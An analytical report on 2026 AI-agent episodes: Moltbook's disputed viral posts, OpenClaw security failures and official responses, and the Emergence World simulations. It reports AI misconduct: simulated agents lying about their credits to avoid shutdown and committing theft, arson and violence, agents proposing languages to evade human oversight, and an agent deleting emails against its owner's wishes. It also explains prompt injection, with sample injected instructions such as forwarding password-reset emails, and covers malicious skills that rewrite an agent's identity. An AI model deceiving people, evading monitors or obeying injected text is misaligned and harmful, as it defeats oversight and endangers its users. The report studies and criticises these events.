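Meta agreed to buy Moltbook despite these doubts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported the agreement on March 10, less than six weeks after the launch. Sobhan's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (2026) noted that Meta did not disclose the price. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join the company's Superintelligence Labs, starting on March 16 according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Meta's chatbots had caused the 2017 scare that Moltbook revived. Shortly before the deal, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said that he didn't find Moltbook particularly interesting, though he was amused by people sneaking in to pose as bots.

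Meta seems to have wanted Moltbook's directory of agents more than their conversations. The Decoder quotes Meta executive Vishal Shah as writing that Moltbook had established a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". By the site's own figures, that was true of only 7% of its registered agents on June 6. Growth had also slowed, from a claimed 1.5 million agents in the first five days to fewer than 8,000 new ones between April 29 and June 6. Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents, much closer to the verified total than to the millions in the headlines.

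## Who wrote the viral Moltbook posts

People wrote some of the most famous posts on Moltbook, either by posing as agents or by telling their agents what to post. Nobody knows who wrote most of the others. The site could not check whether a model had produced a post, and in its first days anyone who found its database could publish under any agent's name. Researchers later tried to infer authorship from when accounts posted. Their results are a good reason not to assume that agents came up with the viral posts themselves, but they don't show that people wrote most of them.

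### The exposed database

404 Media's report on the open database relied on a discovery by security researcher Jameson O'Reilly. Moltbook's web page code contained a key to the database. Such keys are usually safe to publish because database rules limit what their holders can see, but Moltbook launched without those rules. O'Reilly explained in Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* that the published key gave access to every agent's secret key, which worked like a password. Anyone who copied an agent's secret key could post as that agent.

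Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the firm's researchers independently found the same hole within minutes of starting to browse the site. They could also rewrite existing posts, and proved it by replacing one with a test message. A genuine screenshot from that weekend could therefore show words that the named agent had never posted. Moltbook made the last repair at 1:00 a.m. UTC on February 1, more than a day after Karpathy's posts had made the site famous. It isn't known how many people had used the hole by then.

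Even after the repair, it was unclear who was writing the posts, because a person could pose as an agent without a stolen key. A person could register an account and post text through it with a simple command, and the site would label the text as an agent's post.

Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", since about 17,000 owners had registered 1.5 million agents. The average of 88 agents per owner is misleading, because one person could register a huge number of agents with a simple script. The ratio is also poor evidence of who wrote any particular post.

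### Tracing the screenshots

Harlan Stewart looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, so he had no obvious motive to play down an AI conspiracy. In a post quoted in 9to5Mac's *Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI uprising*, he wrote that two were "linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps" and that the third showed "a post that doesn't exist". Reason (2026) wrote more cautiously that the third post may never have existed, which leaves open the possibility that someone deleted it.

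9to5Mac called the posts fake, a stronger claim than Stewart made about the two with commercial links. Someone who sells a messaging app for agents has an obvious reason to want an agent to demand private messages. But the agent may still have chosen the words, perhaps after being told to promote the product.

This kind of promotion extended beyond a few screenshots. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranked accounts by how often they lay on the shortest path between other accounts in the network. An agent called eudaemon_0 ranked second, and its profile offered to help agents "connect securely with each other" through a service named ClaudeConnect.

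The clearest fake is the post that Karpathy shared, in which a supposed agent complained that "we perform for a public audience" and called for spaces that people couldn't observe. MIT Technology Review found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). The Daily Dot reports that another X user published screenshots showing how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". The screenshots showed that faking a post was easy, but they didn't prove the user's conclusion that everything on Moltbook was fake.

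People investigated these few cases because they were famous or suspicious. O'Reilly suspected that people had scripted other viral posts too, but he said in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that the extent was "close to impossible to measure", because the site received only the finished text, which didn't show what had produced it.

### A test based on timing

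The researcher Ning Li, whose results Complex reported, tried to determine whether agents were posting by themselves or people were prompting them. OpenClaw agents visited Moltbook on a schedule, about every four hours, while people post at irregular times. Li therefore took regular gaps between an account's posts as a sign that the agent was running by itself, and irregular gaps as a sign that a person was prompting it.

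To measure regularity, Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average:

CV = s / x̄.

Dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average makes it possible to compare an account that posts every hour with one that posts once a day. If an account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours, the average is 4.25 hours, the standard deviation is 0.5 hours and the coefficient of variation is about 0.12. A second account with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 9, 0.3 and 14 hours has a similar average, 4.72 hours, but its standard deviation is 6.44 hours and its coefficient is about 1.4. The second account looks like a person who posts three times in 18 minutes, then sleeps before posting again.

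Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. The data covered Moltbook's first 14 days and included 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts. Li could classify only 9,838 of these accounts, because the other 82% had posted fewer than five times. By this test, 15.3% of the 9,838 were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

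Li then searched for the first appearance of six viral phenomena and looked at the timing of posts by the account behind each one. As a check, Li used an outage that followed the discovery of the open database. According to Li, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reasoned that topics that depended on people's efforts would become rarer afterwards.

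| Phenomenon | Timing of the first account | Fall in share of posts after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Anti-human manifestos | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
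| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

The version of the study that Complex quoted traced only three of the six to irregular accounts. Li later added the anti-human manifestos because they declined steeply after the outage, although the first account to post one fell between the two classes.

### Why irregular timing proves little

Automated accounts can also have irregular timing. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied the 100 busiest accounts that were still active at the end of a 40-day period. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, yet they were plainly automated. The most active had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts and set their threshold for irregularity at 0.7, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Li's. But if 99%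 of the automated accounts in a group are irregular, irregular timing can raise the odds that a person controls an account by a factor of at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01, even if every human-run account is irregular.

A less frantic agent can also fail the test. At each visit to Moltbook, an agent might or might not post. If it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, the coefficient of variation of its gaps is

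√(1 − p).

An agent that posts on half its visits has a coefficient of about 0.71, and one that posts on a quarter of them has a coefficient of about 0.87. Both would fall in Li's middle category even if no human had intervened. An agent would score below 0.5 only if it posted on more than three-quarters of its visits.

Interruptions have an even larger effect. If an agent has ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 48 because its owner's computer was off for two days, its coefficient is about 1.7. Moltbook's own outage would have put a long gap into the record of any agent that posted both before and after it, and Li mentions removing only gaps under a second. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem with its own agents. They were scheduled to visit every 20 minutes, but server problems and usage limits stopped some sessions,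 which the researchers restarted by hand, occasionally at a different interval.

Li's most quotable finding was that no viral phenomenon began with a clearly autonomous account, but timing could classify only four of the six originators. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random have about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including no autonomous ones. Li could therefore easily have gotten this result even if viral ideas were no more likely than other posts to come from people.

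The first account to use a keyword may also have had no connection to the posts that spread. Li's keywords for consciousness included "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought it read like careful human writing, but language models regularly produce that kind of essay.

The outage is a weaker check than it appears. Li reports that human-influenced accounts returned first, since 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li also explains a jump in autonomous accounts over the following days by saying that scheduled agents resumed before their owners got involved again. These explanations contradict each other, yet Li counts both patterns as support for the method. The dates are also doubtful. Li's start and end times are almost 68 hours apart, and Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded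 a spike in activity around February 1 and 2, when the site was supposedly offline. The topics might have faded anyway, as internet jokes usually do within a week.

Li also scored posts for signs of human direction, such as advertising, and sorted the owners' X accounts by features such as whether they had any followers. Neither measure showed an association with timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both. Li interpreted this to mean that each measure captures a different aspect of human involvement, but it's at least as likely that one or more of them don't capture it at all. Li acknowledged having no set of posts with known authors, which could have settled this. Li also warned that errors might remain in a study completed in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools.

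### What survives

Li's skepticism about the viral posts is still reasonable, but the best support for it comes from tracing individual posts, not from the timing test. Reporters and researchers have traced several famous posts to people or products, and nobody has traced one to an agent that clearly came up with the idea alone. Anyone using the posts as evidence of what agents spontaneously want would need at least one such case.

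Li's tracing is most convincing for the phrase "my human". Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found it in about 9.4% of early messages and thought it had emerged as a norm on the platform. Li found the phrase in the instructions that Moltbook gave every agent, which suggested that they "share something you helped your human with today". The apparent norm therefore came at least partly from the site's own prompt.

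Li also found that just four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the data, nearly all of them on February 5. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. This is strong evidence of a coordinated script, although the comments were more varied than one would expect from a single operator.

Other estimates of human involvement are much lower. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) put the share of active posters with some human steering at only 15–20%. It relied partly on what profiles disclosed, and a person secretly writing an agent's lines would be unlikely to say so there. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledged that it hadn't checked whether all the accounts were non-human and limited its conclusions accordingly.

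The disagreement is partly about what counts as steering. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how an owner's text files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, which makes the agent more like a "programmable persona" than an independent actor. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes a stronger view, that nothing happens on the site "without explicit human direction". That is true of the setup but not of every post. For example, an owner who writes "be curious and a little gloomy" and then leaves the agent running for a week influences everything it posts without choosing any of the sentences.

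The philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) argues in *Autoreflection* that some agents were certainly not being operated by people. She examined three whose posts had machine signatures that, in her view, rule out a human operator. Her examples of agents' writing include a scheme for vetting software, modeled on the chains of transmission that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet. Precise timestamps can show that a program sent a text, but not where the idea came from. Lewis allows that agents may take such cultural material from their training or their users' prompts.

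Many Moltbook posts have more than one author. The owner may have written the agent's personality and Moltbook may have suggested a topic, while the model generated the text. In a screenshot, the whole post appears to be the agent's work.

### Did the agents form a society?

The viral posts were a tiny fraction of what appeared on Moltbook. Even if people wrote all of them, the millions of other posts might show agents developing a social life of their own. Researchers disagree about whether they show this.

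Holtz, who studied Moltbook's first three and a half days, saw little real conversation. Posts typically got their first comment within 24 seconds, but the exchange usually ended there. When one agent replied to another, the second had ever replied to the first only about 20% of the time, compared with 30–70% on some human networks. Exact copies made up 34.1% of all messages, and seven templates accounted for 16.1%. Some of these advertised a Trump-themed memecoin.

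Giordano De Marzo, Andres Marin and Garcia reached a more favorable view in an October 2026 revision covering eight months. They found many of the statistical patterns that researchers know from human sites. A few posts attracted enormous discussions while most got little attention, and a ten-hour-old post gained comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old one, much as on Twitter. Upvotes were an exception. On Reddit, they grow about in proportion to the number of comments, n. On Moltbook, they grew in proportion to

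n^0.79,

so a discussion ten times as long had only about six times as many upvotes. The difference persisted after the researchers had tested several explanations, including downvotes and the popularity of the author.

| Study | Data up to (2026) | Posts | Comments | Finding about threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | January 31 | 13,875 | 115,031 | 93.5% of comments got no reply |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | March 9 | 1.3 million | 6.7 million | 85.6% of threads had no replies to comments |
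| Garcia | October 6 | 4.2 million | 19.6 million | 13.2% of threads with at least 25 comments had no replies to comments |

The last two rows seem to conflict partly because they describe different threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues included every thread with at least one comment, and the typical thread had only two commenters, so there was seldom much to reply to. Garcia and his co-authors looked at longer discussions, which had more chances to branch. Zerhoudi and colleagues also collected only some of the nested replies, which would have made threads look flatter than they were. Both teams found shallow discussions. Even the longer ones in Garcia's data usually went no more than three levels deep, and additional comments made them wider rather than deeper.

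The studies also handled spam differently. Garcia and his co-authors dropped only 0.8% of posts, but those carried about 10 million comments, roughly half of the comments they had stored. Holtz left the spam in when counting duplicates. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) removed 449,161 of 2.1 million posts, mainly from automated cryptocurrency channels. It then compared the rest with six busy boards on PTT, a Taiwanese forum for people, and found more evaluative talk on every human board, although the choice of busy boards favored the humans.

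The main disagreement is about what the human-like patterns mean. Garcia and his co-authors think they suggest complex group behavior like that of people. Holtz points out, more convincingly, that such patterns also arise in networks with no social life. If agents mostly comment on whatever is at the top of the feed, popular posts will become more popular even if no agent cares what another wrote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) supports Holtz. Its researchers found that agents barely adapted to feedback or to one another, and that no agent stayed influential for long.

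Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the site's instruction file did change the agents' behavior. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist they ran at each visit. A redesign of that checklist in early March halved the number of daily posts. This finding is more useful for judging risk than the manifestos are, because it shows who had real influence over the agents.

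Garcia and his co-authors acknowledge that they can't fully verify the agents' autonomy, but argue that people could not have controlled so many individual interactions. That is surely right about 19.6 million comments, but one person could have typed a few dozen viral posts in an afternoon, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

### Posts proposing new languages

The study closest to the original alarm is *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), by Beltoft, Brach and colleagues. They searched the data collected for *The Moltbook Files* (2026) for posts that proposed new languages for agents. A rule-based search produced about 6,000 matches, of which a language model kept 518. About eleven in twelve matches were therefore false alarms, which is another reason to be wary of Li's keyword counts.

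Most of the proposals were unrelated to secrecy. The largest group, with 166 posts, was about saving tokens, the units of text that models process and users pay for. Another 106 posts proposed new natural languages, and 59 proposed languages for evading human oversight.

Beltoft and colleagues had a model judge how well posts aligned with human values, and it rated the 59 posts about evading oversight lower than the others. This adds little to how the posts had already been sorted, since a post about hiding from people will naturally score badly. The researchers couldn't determine how spontaneous the ideas were, so the posts are weak evidence that agents want to hide anything.

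The posts are better evidence of what agents could do if someone told them to. Other language models could learn each proposed language from its description alone, so agents could easily adopt one, but a monitoring model could also easily read it if the description was public. Some proposals involved hiding messages inside ordinary sentences, and a monitor might not detect those messages. Such a scheme would work equally well whether a person or an agent had thought of it.

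## OpenClaw, 2026: security warnings and government restrictions

OpenClaw, the free program that most Moltbook agents ran on, let a language model operate its owner's computer, which would have worried security experts even without Moltbook. Between February and May 2026, authorities in China, the Netherlands, Thailand, Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore warned people about it, and some Chinese state bodies banned it. The officials wrote about stolen passwords, leaked files and accidental deletions, and hardly mentioned the machine revolt described in headlines.

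### What users gave it access to

Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw in November 2025. Owners connect it to a language model of their choice. *Case Study* (2026), by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists everyday uses such as drafting emails, coordinating schedules and compiling research from several websites.

To tidy an inbox, an agent must be able to read and delete email. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD (2026), warned that agents like OpenClaw can by default access files, emails, account credentials and data saved in the browser. OpenClaw can also run commands on the computer, so if it misunderstands a request, it can do nearly as much damage as a careless owner could. AutoGPT offered some of this access in 2023, but it lost track of its tasks so often that few people would have trusted it with their accounts.

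Owners could add abilities by installing "skills", folders of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tell the agent how to do a particular job. Anyone could publish a skill on a public marketplace called ClawHub. By early February, OpenClaw had more than 100,000 GitHub stars, and Steinberger said two million people had visited in a single week, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

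### Prompt injection and the three conditions

Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarize a pancake recipe from a website. At the bottom of the page, in pale gray type, the cook has asked AI assistants to finish with a short poem about lobsters. The agent gives the owner the recipe summary and a poem. The cook didn't have to break into any system, because the model received the owner's request and the page's text together and followed instructions from both.

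Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an agent reads, so that the agent obeys them as if its user had given them. Simon Willison, who coined the term, writes that language models can't reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source. In his example, someone emails the agent to say that its owner wants all password reset messages forwarded to the sender and then deleted from the inbox.

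Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data this way:

- The agent can read private data.
- It also reads text that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way to send information out.

This kind of theft requires all three conditions. An agent with no private data has nothing for an attacker to steal, and one that reads only its owner's files never sees the attacker's message. An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook usually met all three conditions, since it had its owner's files, read strangers' posts and could publish. It could have leaked a password in a forum post, without using email.

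Software companies sell filters that are supposed to catch such instructions. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, with good reason. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% for 20 attempts and 99.4% for 100. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker can easily keep changing the wording.

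Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because an assistant that reads and answers incoming email meets all three conditions by design.

### What went wrong

Some of the problems were ordinary software bugs. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) warned on February 4 about a flaw that the security firm DepthFirst had found in late January. In March, *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), from Western Australia's government security center (WASOC), described a critical flaw in older versions that let a malicious website hijack a developer's agent without the developer doing anything. It added that WASOC had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw on the state government's networks.

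On February 1, the firm Koi Security disclosed an organized campaign to distribute malicious skills on ClawHub. Koi had audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, a figure it later raised to 824, as *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports. By February 5, another security team had counted at least 1,184, all from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that a publisher needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. The malicious skills stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys people use to log in to servers and pay for AI models.

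Most of the attacks used old tricks. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills and found that 607 of them (86%) presented a useful-looking task but listed malware as something the user or agent had to install first. A few exploited what is new about agents. Two skills, one of them called moltbookagent, rewrote the description of what the agent was. An owner who then saw the agent behaving strangely might have blamed the model rather than the person who had changed the agent's instructions.

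Koi's first count works out at 12% of the marketplace, a figure the law firm Freshfields was still citing on April 10 in *Agentic AI security risks* (2026). Ten days later, researchers took a snapshot of ClawHub, by then 23 times as large as when Koi counted, and confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157, or about 1%. By July 15, only 23 of the 627 could still be found in the public registry, according to *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026). The two percentages come from different methods, and the April researchers may have missed some malicious skills, so the drop doesn't measure how much safer the marketplace became. Such percentages also mean little when twelve accounts can upload a thousand files in a few days. The number of people who installed a malicious skill would be far more informative, but the attackers had inflated their download counts.

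Many owners also left their agents open to the internet. According to Freshfields, the security firm Censys counted more than 21,000 exposed installations, many of them leaking unencrypted keys and login details.

Other failures involved no attacker. One user's agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), a Thai government notice, repeated the story of a Meta employee who couldn't stop the program from deleting emails. These are single anecdotes, and some others that circulated were weaker evidence. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported a developer's account that thieves had nearly maxed out a friend's credit card, but the friend had exposed his own browser to the internet through a remote desktop.

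*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analyzes 162 Reddit posts describing concrete security concerns, filtered from more than 25,000 about OpenClaw, and 180 issues from the project's own GitHub page. The most common concerns were poor access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution of commands. In one typical case, reconstructed with dummy passwords, a user asks the agent to debug a project, and the agent opens a settings file and includes the secrets in its answer. Akhond and colleagues treat these as reports, not as proven security holes. Because people who complain on Reddit aren't a random sample, the study is good evidence of the kinds of problems people had, but not of how often an average user had one.

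### China's restrictions and subsidies

An advisory on OpenClaw appeared on February 5 in the software vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry. It warned that installations with default or poorly chosen settings were at high risk of attack and data leaks. According to CGTN, the advisory asked users to check what they had exposed to the internet, tighten permissions and protect their passwords. It did not tell them to stop using the program. CGTN's reporter mentioned Moltbook only at the end of the article, as background.

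Stronger measures came in March. By then, Chinese cloud companies were offering one-click access to OpenClaw, and people were calling its use "raising lobsters", after the program's mascot. On March 10, China's national computer emergency center warned of hidden instructions in web pages, malicious plugins and accidentally deleted email, as Liao and Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*.

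The next day Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that state-owned companies and government agencies, including the largest banks, had received notices about the software. The Star carried the full story as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some notices barred staff from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company network, and one source said a ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval first. The Tom's Hardware headline, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, made these notices sound like a single national ban.

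Also on March 11, by the date in Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), the ministry's database published its "six dos and six don'ts". The full text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), pairs each recommendation with a prohibition:

1. Use the latest official version, not copies from third parties or old releases.
2. Limit exposure to the internet.
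3. Grant only the permissions a task needs, require confirmation before the agent deletes files or sends data, and don't install it from an administrator account.
4. Read a skill's code before installing it, and refuse any skill that asks the user to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password.
5. Guard against scams and browser hijacking, and avoid unknown websites and untrusted documents.
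6. Keep patching, and don't turn off detailed logs.

These are good rules. The fourth directly addresses the fake installation step that *MalSkillBench* found in 86% of its sample. The fifth is much less practical, because an agent that never opens an unfamiliar page or document isn't much use for research.

On March 22 the emergency center and an industry association published further recommendations for users, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026). A national standards committee issued draft guidelines later that month.

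Meanwhile, local governments were offering companies subsidies to build on OpenClaw. Liao and Chen report that a development zone in Hefei offered up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in computing vouchers, and that Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 4 million yuan for demonstration projects. Tom's Hardware gives 2 million yuan for Longgang and describes the policy as a draft still open for comment. Wuxi and Changshu also had support schemes.

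The two policies conflicted only in part. The restrictions covered office machines at banks and state bodies, where a leak could do serious damage, and the subsidies went to companies developing products. But every subsidized product could bring in users who had never read the ministry's advice. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators react to new technology with extraordinary speed, but that adoption of agents was still outpacing them.

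### Responses elsewhere, and a request that came before Moltbook

The clearest example of a news story leading to an official response comes from the Netherlands. On February 4, the newspaper NRC called a fast-growing autonomous assistant a "disaster waiting to happen". Two days later, a member of parliament, Zwinkels, submitted nine questions about the article. The Dutch data protection authority issued its own warning about OpenClaw on February 12. State secretary Aerdts answered Zwinkels on April 29 in *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026). Aerdts shared the concerns and advised people not to use OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data, but proposed no new law and mostly explained how the EU's existing AI Act and privacy rules apply.

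After the Dutch warning, Britain's data protection commissioner instead described agents as a future concern, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*. But the commissioner's office had published a report on agents in January.

Hong Kong's technology secretary, Sun Dong, said on March 16 that his bureau had told departments not to install OpenClaw on computers linked to the government network, citing excessive permissions, data leaks and system breaches (The Peninsula's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026)). The privacy commissioner issued an alert the same day and formal guidance on agents on August 25 (MLex's *Hong Kong privacy regulator issues guidance on agentic AI* (2026)). In Singapore, CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), published on May 28, recommends, for example, giving an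 agent its own short-lived passwords and testing that it actually stops when approval is required.

In the United States, the standards institute NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on January 8, twenty days before Moltbook opened. The request was therefore not a reaction to Moltbook, although the public comment period closed on March 9, in the middle of the OpenClaw scare. NIST had already named indirect prompt injection in the request and asked what special risks arise when agents interact with other agents. In *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, the trade publication FedScoop linked the request to growing commercial interest in agents.

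Moltbook could still have influenced the replies, since it opened 40 days before the comment period ended. NIST's later *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security practices still matter but need adapting for agents. Respondents could easily have reached that conclusion without Moltbook.

### What officials were responding to

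The NIST dates also give reason for caution about the other cases. China's first advisory came eight days after Moltbook's launch, but also four days after Koi exposed the malicious skills, about a week after DepthFirst found its flaw, and during a rush to install the program. Any of these could have prompted it. An advisory that week was likely whether or not officials had seen any posts about overthrowing humanity, so its timing barely helps to show what prompted it.

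The wording of the documents is more useful, because if officials had acted out of fear of a machine revolt, what they asked people to do would probably reflect that fear.

| Document (2026) | Main risks named | Closest it comes to an agent out of control |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, January 8 | Hijacking, poisoned training data, backdoors | Models that pursue "misaligned objectives" without any attacker |
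| Chinese ministry's rules (Huanqiu), March 11 | Malicious skills, intrusion, leaked passwords | A trading agent that keeps placing orders because nothing cuts it off |
| PCPD, March 16 | Excessive access, data breaches, malicious plugins | An agent that misreads a command and deletes all of a user's email |
| Zwinkels and Aerdts, April 29 | Account takeover, data leaks, unclear responsibility | Users who lose control over what their assistants do |
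| CSA, May 28 | Unpatched flaws, weak access controls, malicious skills | Unauthorized actions after someone hijacks the agent |

None of the five mentions Moltbook. The strongest language about disobedience is in a separate Chinese warning to industrial firms, also published by Huanqiu. It says OpenClaw may ignore an operator's legitimate instructions and issue faulty ones that stop a production line or wreck equipment. But it attributes this to a flaw in how the program controls permissions, and its remedy is to withhold system-level access. NIST's document, which predates the headlines, comes closest to their theme.

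There is no visible sign that the stories about rebellion misdirected these governments. Officials might have privately feared a rebellion and written only about passwords because a cybersecurity agency can do something about them. But their advice matched the documented failures well, which would be surprising if the screenshots had been their main source.

Publicity about security, by contrast, probably did speed up the official response. The Dutch questions cite a newspaper article by name, and Hong Kong's commissioner began by noting that the risks of OpenClaw "have provoked discussion recently". Krebs on Security (2026) wrote on March 8 that agents were rapidly changing organizations' security priorities, and pointed to weeks of "eyebrow-raising headlines". Much of that coverage was about real weaknesses. Fortune ran a headline about agents plotting to overthrow humans on February 6,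 and six days later published a piece on why security experts were telling people to beware (Goldman's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, 2026).

Moltbook may have contributed indirectly by making OpenClaw famous. That would have drawn in security researchers and reporters, but also thousands of new users whose passwords could be stolen, and nobody has worked out which effect was larger. Quick warnings also do little if people don't act on them. Apart from the bans at some state bodies, nearly everything officials published was advice, which each owner had to put into practice. Singapore's regulator wrote that accepting OpenClaw's risks should be "an intentional decision, and not the result of default configurations that were overlooked". When version 2.0 came out at the end of August, its sandbox for running untrusted code was still off by default.

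## Emergence World, 2026

Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses, wrote the instructions for the agents in its simulated town, Emergence World, and logged their actions. This gave it far more control than anyone had over Moltbook. It published results from two simulations, in May and September 2026, and headlines described crime sprees, arson and a vote to kill. The agents did these things inside the simulation, but the company had given them the tools to do so, and some of its instructions encouraged conflict.

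### The town and its rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026), a paper by the company's own researchers, describes the first simulation. The researchers ran five copies of the town, each with ten agents. Four copies each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The simulation was planned to last 15 days.

The agents had more than 120 tools, which were commands for actions such as walking somewhere, sending a message or writing a blog post. An agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. To recharge, it had to go home and spend credits. Each agent started with three credits and could win more by describing its recent achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. It could also beg for credits or steal them. The other way to die was to be removed by a proposal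 that 70% of the agents supported.

A "crime" was a successful use of one of three tools, which let an agent punch another agent, take up to ten credits from an agent nearby, or set fire to a building, closing it for four hours. An agent that died stopped taking part, but the model behind it kept running for its other users.

### The counts and the labels

The crime totals below come from the company's blog post, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the labels from the paper.

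| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Company's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | Stability |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | Shared hallucination |
| Grok | 183 | 0, after about four days | Collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | Dysfunction |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Complexity |

The total for the mixed world is uncertain. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, not 352, and it lists 28 arsons for an agent called Flora in one place and 56 in another.

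The labels are the researchers' judgments, and they don't always fit the paper's definitions. The paper defines collapse as fewer than half of the agents still operating before the end, which also describes the GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds. "Dysfunction" is supposed to mean that the population survived, but every GPT-5-mini agent died because it neglected the actions needed to stay alive.

Akkil and colleagues also suggest that crime in the mixed world may have leveled off because the agents developed some restraint. But according to the blog post, the crime total stopped rising when seven of the ten agents had died, which is a simpler explanation.

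Claude's clean record covers only punching, theft and arson. When Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against the town's financial records, they confirmed more lies in the Claude world than in any other. In 18 messages, Claude agents claimed to have no credits and begged for one to avoid shutting down, though they still had some. The raw count exaggerates the problem, because a lie told to five agents counted as five. But the blog post doesn't mention the lying, and Fortune (2026) described the Claude world as the most socially stable.

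### How the instructions invited trouble

Malwarebytes, a security firm, pointed out that the researchers had forbidden theft and violence but given the agents tools for both. The paper says the tools exist "to create genuine moral dilemmas".

The published prompts required agents to maintain a level of "influence" and listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore it, before adding that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description included an instruction to use it "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads more like guidance for playing a character than a ban. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to manufacture conflict, including through "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can".

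The company lists deception and hoarding among its explicit prohibitions, but neither the published prompt nor the town's starting constitution forbids them. Elsewhere, the paper describes deception as breaking no explicit rule.

According to Shaastra (2026), a magazine published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, two agents fell in love and one later voted to delete itself. The prompt had encouraged romance by telling all the agents to hug, kiss and flirt because physical gestures were more memorable than words.

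The simulation did not force agents to commit crimes, since Claude's agents had the same instructions and committed none. It is therefore reasonable evidence that these models respond differently to the same temptations. It is much weaker evidence of how often agents would misbehave in an ordinary job, where they would not be told, as they were in the simulation, that punching another agent would restore their influence.

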